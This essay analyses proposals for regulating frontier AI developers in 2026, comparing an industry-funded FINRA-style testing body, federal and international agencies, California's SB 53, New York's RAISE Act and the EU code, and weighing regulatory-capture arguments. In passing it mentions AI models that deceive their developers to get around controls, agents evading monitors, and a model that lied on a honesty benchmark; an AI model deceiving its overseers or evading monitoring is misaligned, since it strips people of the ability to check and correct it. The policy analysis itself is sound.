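This would be a substantial change from self-assessment, because an outside body would write the tests and, in the mandatory stage, decide whether a model had passed. But a review just before release would not cover what a company does with a model during development, and would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Hassabis included good internal security among the practices the proposed body would encourage, but gave less detail about how it would check them.

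The proposal is also vague about the move from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis gave no date and did not say who would decide whether the tests worked. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

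Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point about international finance. He argued that bodies such as the Basel banking committee were effective because countries and banks that ignored their standards faced real consequences. TechCentral quotes him as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

### How FINRA works, and how well

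FINRA has much more power than an ordinary trade association. A brokerage that deals with the American public generally has to join, pay fees and follow FINRA's rules, so it cannot escape them by resigning. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, so FINRA cannot do whatever its members want.

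The arrangement lets the government use the industry's money and expertise. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year. A bill in Congress would transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC, but the SEC has lost hundreds of employees and might struggle to do the extra work. But the number of examinations does not show that they are strict, and critics from both parties are unhappy with the results.

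Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has argued that its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend enough on compliance.

Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting's analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought should have been labeled. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but its analysis used public information that others can check.

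An industry-funded AI body would depend more on each member's fees than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and most could leave without much effect on its budget. If the six signatories of the White House accord funded an AI body equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. A threat to stop paying would then be serious, unless the law made the fees compulsory, as it effectively does for brokers.

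The body might also lack enough independent experts, since many people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to. One protection could be government oversight, like the SEC's supervision of FINRA, but it works only if the agency understands the subject. The SEC knows much more about brokers than about whether an AI agent can evade its monitors, so it could be as poorly placed to judge a model as aviation officials were to judge the 737 MAX.

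### An aviation-style agency or an international forum

Amodei and Sam Altman proposed different structures in the same summer. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block an unsafe model from its first day. Altman suggested a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. The forum would certify countries and companies, and could limit their access to markets and frontier models if they did not comply. The comparison below draws on Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

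| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA | Federal Aviation Administration | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who decides | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A federal agency | A US-led international forum |
| Power at the start | Voluntary reviews | Can block a release | Certification, with access to models and markets as leverage |
| Main difficulty | May depend too much on the companies that fund it | Needs a new law and enough expert staff | Needs agreement between governments |

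Amodei's agency would have the clearest authority. It would also address the criticism that the companies want to police themselves, since they would not fund or run it. But Congress would have to create it, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Hassabis's body could start without a law, so it might be working sooner, but with less power.

An American body has no direct authority over foreign developers, a problem that Altman's forum addresses. Under Hassabis's plan, a Chinese company would have to pass the tests only if it wanted to offer its model in the United States. It could still build a model for its own government or publish one for anyone to download. An international forum could reach further, but only if China and other countries agreed to take part. Nuclear inspectors have found it easier to monitor declared facilities than to discover secret ones, and secret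 software would be even harder to discover.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" even though Anthropic had asked for a stronger agency. The proposals would all have someone other than the developer test a model before release. They also come from companies with the lawyers and technical staff to pass such tests, which is why Axios raised the possibility that the proposals would entrench the leading companies.

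### The cost of a month's delay

David Sacks, who left his White House post in the spring but continued to advise Trump, objected that government approval would slow American companies. In June he estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was talking about an agency modelled on the drug regulator, before Hassabis published his plan, but the objection applies to any compulsory review.

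On Sacks's figures, a 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead. That is a real loss if a month matters, but it would not necessarily grow with every model. If each release takes one month longer and work on the next model continues as before, the whole schedule moves back by one month and stays there. The review would also be shorter than Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay in training its next model in November.

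The delays would add up if reviews interrupted development. In August the government and leading developers agreed on a voluntary 30-day review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies would have to keep submitted models in highly secure environments and limit their own employees' access. A company that uses its newest model to help build the next one could lose a month of that help with each review. But these limits might also prevent accidents inside the company, which a review of public release alone would miss.

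In July, Sacks thought the FINRA idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. By August he was calling voluntary standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", because a later law could make them compulsory and shut out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported his comments. He had reason to expect compulsory rules, since Hassabis had openly proposed them, but such rules could treat open-weight models differently.

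Sacks preferred product liability to an approval system, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Liability involves no waiting period and gives companies a reason to find problems themselves. It works less well for the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover, because courts act after the harm and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

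### What existed by December 2026

The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's plan in July. Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly called Trump in mid-August to raise concerns about a national regulator. At the start of September, the White House was still considering either a FINRA-style body or voluntary ratings like those for films, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

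The August review is the nearest thing to Hassabis's 30-day test, but government officials run it, and companies choose whether to take part. The administration decided not to publish the rules or the thresholds that determine which models they cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same rules to every company. Nolan reported that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

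Hassabis had hoped to see his standards body operating before the end of 2026. He had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive by early August, and by early December the administration had announced no such body. The companies did agree in the September accord to meet regularly and develop common safety standards. These meetings could eventually lead to an industry regulator, but the accord provides no staff to inspect companies and no power to stop a release.

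## What changes when a law makes companies follow their own frameworks?

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). This is a form of *enforced self-regulation*, in which companies write their own rules and the state penalises violations.

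### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework on ten topics, from capability thresholds to the protection of model weights, and comply with it. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

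New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York will still supervise companies more closely than California does, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and report every year, according to Government Technology.

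The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
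|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same revenue threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | A framework, plus summaries of risk assessments with each new model | A framework | A framework, which they may summarise |
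| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Who checks | No regular inspector; the attorney general can sue | The new state office; the attorney general can also sue | The European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
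| When it applies | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois had approved a similar law, SB 315, by June 2026. Like the others, it requires developers to publish a framework and to assess and reduce risks, but it also requires outside evaluation. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Developers in those two states only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

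### Why a precise promise costs more

A company that is liable for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with. Suppose it is choosing between two versions of a clause on how well its model refuses to help with biological weapons.

| Testable | Discretionary |
|---|---|
| Before release, an outside team will make 1,000 attempts to get weapons instructions from the model. We will not release it if more than 10 succeed. | Before release, we will test the model's safeguards as appropriate. We may delay the release if we judge the remaining risk unacceptable. |

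If 25 attempts succeed and the company releases the model anyway, its own test results prove that it has broken the testable clause. The release is just as dangerous to the public under the discretionary clause, but it complies as long as the company judged the risk acceptable.

Suppose the company sees a 20% chance of failing the test, and fixing the model would cost $50 million in delays. If the penalty for a breach is $1 million, releasing the model and paying the penalty is cheaper than fixing it, so the testable clause costs $200,000 on average (20% of $1 million). If the penalty is $100 million, fixing the model is cheaper, and the clause costs $10 million on average (20% of $50 million). The discretionary clause costs nothing in either case. A higher penalty therefore makes the company more likely to keep a precise promise, but also gives it a stronger reason not to make one.

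The example assumes that the state detects every breach, and it leaves out the reputation a company may gain by being precise. But it helps to explain why raising fines alone might backfire. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law fully covers, so it is unlikely to deter a breach that would earn the company much more than that. Europe's fines are large enough to change a company's decision, which makes it more important that Europe also controls what the frameworks contain.

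xAI provides a real example of a precise promise. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies. Critics could make this complaint only because xAI had published a number. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company that did the same today might face a fine, which it could avoid by leaving the number out.

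Anthropic may already have responded to this incentive. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic may also have wanted a stable legal text, since it revises its voluntary policy often, but the split leaves its most detailed promises the hardest to enforce.

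SB 53 may still apply indirectly to voluntary policies. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could therefore face a penalty.

Liability cannot be the only cause of vague writing, because SaferAI gave low scores to frameworks written before any of these laws applied. Even a precisely worded framework leaves a company discretion over its tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a fine for crossing a threshold without the promised safeguards would add to the pressure to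 find that a model had not crossed it.

### Can the law make frameworks more precise?

The most direct solution is to specify what a framework must contain. SB 53 does this only loosely, because a developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics. For example, the developer must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds, but the law does not set a limit on acceptable risk or require the developer to name a result that would stop a release. The European code goes further by having signatories define measurable risk tiers, although each company still chooses its own.

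*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposed that regulators set the thresholds and the response required at each. A model would reach the third of four levels if, for example, it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could then release it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to a medium level. If the company expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next round of tests, it would have to stop development until adequate safeguards were in place.

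Ayobami compares this to bank stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a crisis. Before the 2008 recession, American banks invented their own crisis scenarios. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to predict the effects. An AI regulator could similarly choose which dangerous tasks to test for and let each company decide how to run the tests. Results would be easier to compare, but the list of tasks would need frequent updates and companies could train their models to do well on it.

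Legislators may also lack the knowledge to write such a list. Gallagher accepts this point but argues that companies should not write the standards either. He suggests copying financial accounting, where a non-profit board of experts, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rules for American public companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that the government decide what outcome it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving it.

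A second solution is to let a regulator reject a vague framework. California's attorney general can sue over a document that does not meet the law's requirements, but a vague description of all ten topics might meet them. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general write rules on the law's definitions. The final version only has the state's Department of Technology advise the legislature on changes, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and might use it to demand more detail. The department would need staff who can tell a weak threshold from a strong one. If it approved a poor framework, the company could cite that approval in its defence.

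Compulsory audits, as in Illinois, do less to solve this problem, because a company can easily pass an audit against a vague framework. Gallagher, for example, expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework. Audits are more useful for checking facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately.

As a last safeguard, SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain why they loosened several of their promises. But the law neither prevents a company from weakening its framework nor sets a standard for the justification. A company could also release a model under the changed framework before publishing its explanation, as long as it published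 within 30 days of the change.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and enforcement so far

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment required at that level. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

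According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two independent critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI and the Midas Project seem to agree on what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised. OpenAI's reading of the framework is hard to rely on as a safety rule, because the extra safeguards would depend on an ability that the company could not reliably test for. OpenAI did disclose this problem, but only on page 29. The allegation is plausible, but it depends on the Midas Project's reading of the framework, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

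SB 53 was already in force by then. If the Preparedness Framework was also OpenAI's framework under the law, the attorney general could have asked a court to decide what the framework required. The law's good-faith exception would not have protected OpenAI from a claim that it failed to comply, because the exception covers only misleading statements. OpenAI could still have argued that the framework was unclear and that it had complied. If it lost, the maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation.

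Google had a similar dispute the same month. In its framework, it had promised new evaluations when an update brought a "material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

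Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53 when a company breaks its own framework. His November lawsuit against OpenAI was still undecided in early December. New York could not penalise anyone under the RAISE Act in 2026 because the law had not yet taken effect.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how few incidents SB 53 requires companies to report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The category closest to the break-in covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers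 report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the law would not necessarily have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner about the Medicare portal.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish them on reports from whistleblowers. The public will learn a little more, but both offices will combine the information and remove names, so readers may still be unable to tell which company broke its promises.

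### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, four of which go beyond requiring companies to follow their own rules. The table combines details from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | Does it go beyond self-written rules? |
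|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks from training and internal use as well as from release | Not much: the company can still do the assessment |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unsafe ones | Yes: outsiders test and the state can decide |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's | Yes, on who checks |
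| Speed limits | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones | Yes: the law sets the rule |
| Pacing the frontier | Authorities can block training or use if a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards | Yes, provided companies do not set the limits |

The waiting period is the easiest of these rules to test, because a date is easier to check than a judgement about risk. But lawmakers would still have to define which models are powerful enough to be covered and what counts as using one model to improve another.

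Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period voluntarily, according to InfoCom. The proposed law would require a delay at least four times as long, which is consistent with the idea that a company will accept more delay if its rivals have to do the same. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, so compliance would not protect them from every lawsuit.

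*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted stricter regulation, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which Amodei's plan would not do. The plan also doesn't specify when the government could block a model, and Anthropic's separate draft bill would allow this only for threats on roughly the scale of the catastrophes SB 53 covers, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

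### Should companies or Congress decide?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is a strength. He thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 on related grounds. It argues that acting too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A law like SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while officials collect evidence for later rules. The report does not consider the law sufficient and says California needs better ways to evaluate models and get information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

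This argument is stronger if the evidence leads to better rules. If companies can meet the law with vague documents, officials may learn little from them, and stricter requirements may be harder to add once companies have built their procedures around the first ones. CSIS found that the strictest state bills in the US failed, while milder ones close to existing industry practice became law. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

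Supporters of a single federal law argue that a developer operating nationwide must track several definitions and deadlines, such as 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. They say Congress could replace these with one rule and assign oversight to an agency with more expertise than most states have. The rewritten RAISE Act has already removed some of the conflict, but more states may pass their own versions.

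A federal law's effect on safety depends on what it contains. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place, according to Gallagher. If Congress had agreed, companies could have lost their legal duty to follow their frameworks. A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states could exceed.

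Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster. In the meantime, SB 53 lets California reduce duplicate paperwork by accepting a federal standard for incident reports that is at least as strict as its own. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard but fails to meet it can still face California's penalty.

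## How could safety rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Amodei wants Congress to impose rules on his own company, and by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for outsiders to test their models. An old explanation from economics for such requests is that a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Critics accuse the leading developers, above all Anthropic, of seeking *regulatory capture*, the bending of regulation away from the public interest and towards a private one.

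### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. The article became the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

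Stigler argued that American oil refiners sought limits on imports instead of cash because a subsidy would attract new refiners, who would claim a share of it. Control over who may enter a market is often worth more than a subsidy to the companies already there. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

An industry can also use rules against a competing technology. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana set a cargo limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains. The limit was 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station, even though a heavy truck damages the road equally in both cases.

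Voters rarely stop safety rules that favour particular companies, because each voter loses too little to make the rules worth investigating. The companies that benefit have much more at stake, so they pay for lobbying and campaigns.

Politicians also need a reason they can give in public. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained that they can get one from groups that support a rule on moral grounds. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they shut the legal competition for a day. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

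In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers who expect to profit from the rules. One company may contain both. Anthropic, for example, employs people who joined because they worry about AI and has investors who want a return. Yandle's later essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* describes something similar in climate politics, where corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy by citing global warming.

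ProMarket (2021) notes that Stigler's theory does not easily explain how regulation begins, because industries so often oppose new rules. Frontier developers have also disagreed about regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly complained to Trump about a national regulator while Anthropic was asking for one. Stigler also found that politics can favour small companies. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas for 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest received 3.8%.

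### When a costly rule still pays

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant company gains from making business more expensive for everyone. In their model, the company competes with many small rivals. Its *residual demand* is what customers still want to buy from it, at each price, after the small rivals have sold as much as they are willing to. A rule that raises the rivals' costs makes them sell less, so the dominant company can raise its price without losing sales. It is sure to gain if

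*rise in the price it can charge at unchanged sales > rise in its own average cost*

Suppose an AI company sells 200 million subscriptions a year at $200 each. A safety rule costs it $1 per subscription and costs its small rivals $10. If the rivals cut back enough for the company to charge $3 more without losing customers, it earns an extra $2 per subscription, or $400 million a year. If customers are more sensitive to price and it can charge only 50 cents more with the same sales, it loses $100 million a year. The same rule can therefore help or hurt the company that asked for it, depending on how sensitive its customers are to price.

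Yandle gives an example from forestry. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81% to $86.6 million.

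Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than a price war, in which the large company loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. A rule can raise the large company's profits immediately, even if no rival closes. They added that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

Much of the cost of an AI safety law would be fixed, unlike the $10 per subscription in the example. A developer writes one framework and runs one set of tests on a model, whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with each sale. A fixed cost gives a rival no direct reason to charge more for the next subscription. It helps the leader mainly if it makes the rival close or stops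 a new company from starting.

### A $20 million rule

Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year, regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million, which could easily be more than the smaller company's entire profit.

The large company may then recover its $20 million. If the small one has 500,000 customers and closes, the large one breaks even by winning 200,000 of them, at a profit of $100 each, and comes out ahead if it wins more.

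Legislators can remove the burden on small companies by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million, the threshold California and New York use.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption can also discourage companies from growing past $500 million in revenue. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before it pays for compliance. Just below the threshold, it earns almost $50 million. Just above it, compliance costs $20 million and profit falls to $30 million, returning to $50 million only when revenue reaches $700 million. A company that expected to grow quickly would accept the temporary drop, but a slower one might avoid crossing the threshold or sell itself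 to a larger competitor.

So the exemption protects the smallest companies but leaves medium-sized ones at a disadvantage to the leader. This affects competition because a newcomer will have to outgrow the exemption before it can seriously challenge the leader. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by adding duties gradually as a company's revenue grows, or by paying for some of the tests.

The $20 million is an invented figure, and the real cost would depend on the law. SB 53 mostly requires a company to write, publish and follow documents, while compulsory outside testing would probably cost more. The gap between large and small companies may also be much smaller than in the example, where the burden is 400 times as heavy for the small one. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter essay against Hassabis's plan, cites a contested 2010 study of the cost of all federal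 regulation. The study estimated $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 people and $7,755 in firms with more than 500. The cost was about 36% higher for the small firms, but the study covers the whole economy and includes many costs that grow with a firm's size.

### Tests, queues, liability and prestige

A company can also gain from a rule by influencing the tests. Under Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would at first help to write the tests, so they would know what the tests measured and could prepare long before anyone else. Axios pointed out that certification would also be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the leading companies.

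The content of a safety test can also favour some companies. Hassabis wants the tests to encourage models that produce human-readable text showing how they reason. The safety reason for this is good, because people can monitor reasoning they can read. But such tests would also favour developers whose models already work this way over a newcomer with a different design, even if the newcomer could show by other means that its model was safe. Yandle warned that companies which already use a technology tend to prefer rules that require it to rules that set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it.

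Waiting for a review can cost a small company more than the paperwork. A start-up with $60 million in the bank, monthly costs of $10 million and no other product would spend a sixth of its money during a 30-day review. A leading developer can keep selling its current model during the review. If examiners are scarce, an early review also becomes valuable. In June 2026 Mehdi Jamei, who runs the start-up Veris AI, raised a related worry about access to new models, which many smaller companies build their products on. He wanted start-ups to get access before the public does, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026).

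Liability could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or fix a flaw. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of these things to the copies that other people run, and users can remove the safeguards. If a law made developers pay for all the harm their users cause, an open-weight developer could not control or predict the cost, and might not find an insurer. This is a problem for Sacks, who wants to protect open-weight models but prefers product liability to an approval system. The size of the problem depends on whether courts would blame the developer for changes that someone else made.

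Compulsory review before release also makes open-weight models less attractive, because part of their appeal is that anyone can use them immediately. Tech Trenches argues that the delay would affect American open-weight developers but not Chinese ones that publish abroad. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, treats limits on open-source models as the first pillar of Amodei's safety proposals. It compares these limits to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug gets through. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

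Finally, a company can use its reputation for safety to win customers. Hassabis expects the official "Frontier Lab" label to carry "significant prestige", and any developer whose model scores high enough could earn it. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may well prefer the one with the label, even for a task that a simpler model could do safely.

But a law can also remove this advantage. If customers pay more for Anthropic's models because they consider the company unusually careful, a law that makes every developer equally careful gives them less reason to pay extra. A developer that cared only about profiting from its reputation might prefer its rivals to stay careless.

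### The accusation

Critics began making the charge before California or New York had passed their laws. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that influential venture capitalists, heads of midsize software companies and supporters of open-source technology were warning that AI laws could eliminate competition. That year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described lobbying by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as "a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (quoted in Tech Trenches).

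LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic warned about a cyberattack carried out with AI. "You’re being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told Senator Chris Murphy, according to Fortune (2025). He thought the warning was meant to manipulate legislators into restricting open-source models.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, called debates about AI causing human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). He was criticising what people were discussing, and someone could agree with him without believing that any company was trying to capture a regulator.

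Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation on 14 October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounts that Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". About eight months later, Sacks wrote in a post reproduced by Newcomer that many more people now agreed with him.

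In August 2026 David Sacks said he feared a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long lines for approval. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself considers it too powerful to centralise. Someone who holds Sacks's view could oppose Anthropic's proposals even if Anthropic were sincere.

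Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and runs an investment firm, has criticised Anthropic even though he has money in it. At a Reuters event in Austin in September, he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also called safety "a real thing" and said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. He would presumably profit if the rules entrenched Anthropic, though he also backs other technology companies.

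Start-up founders spoke about barriers to entry at the same Axios event as Jamei, in a discussion sponsored by a group that lobbies for start-ups. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of Creed, said he saw a lot of "trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, complained that it was almost impossible to comply with every privacy law that applied to his company. His problem is real, but privacy laws apply to far smaller companies than SB 53 does. SB 53 places no large-developer duties on a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model and has never trained a frontier model.

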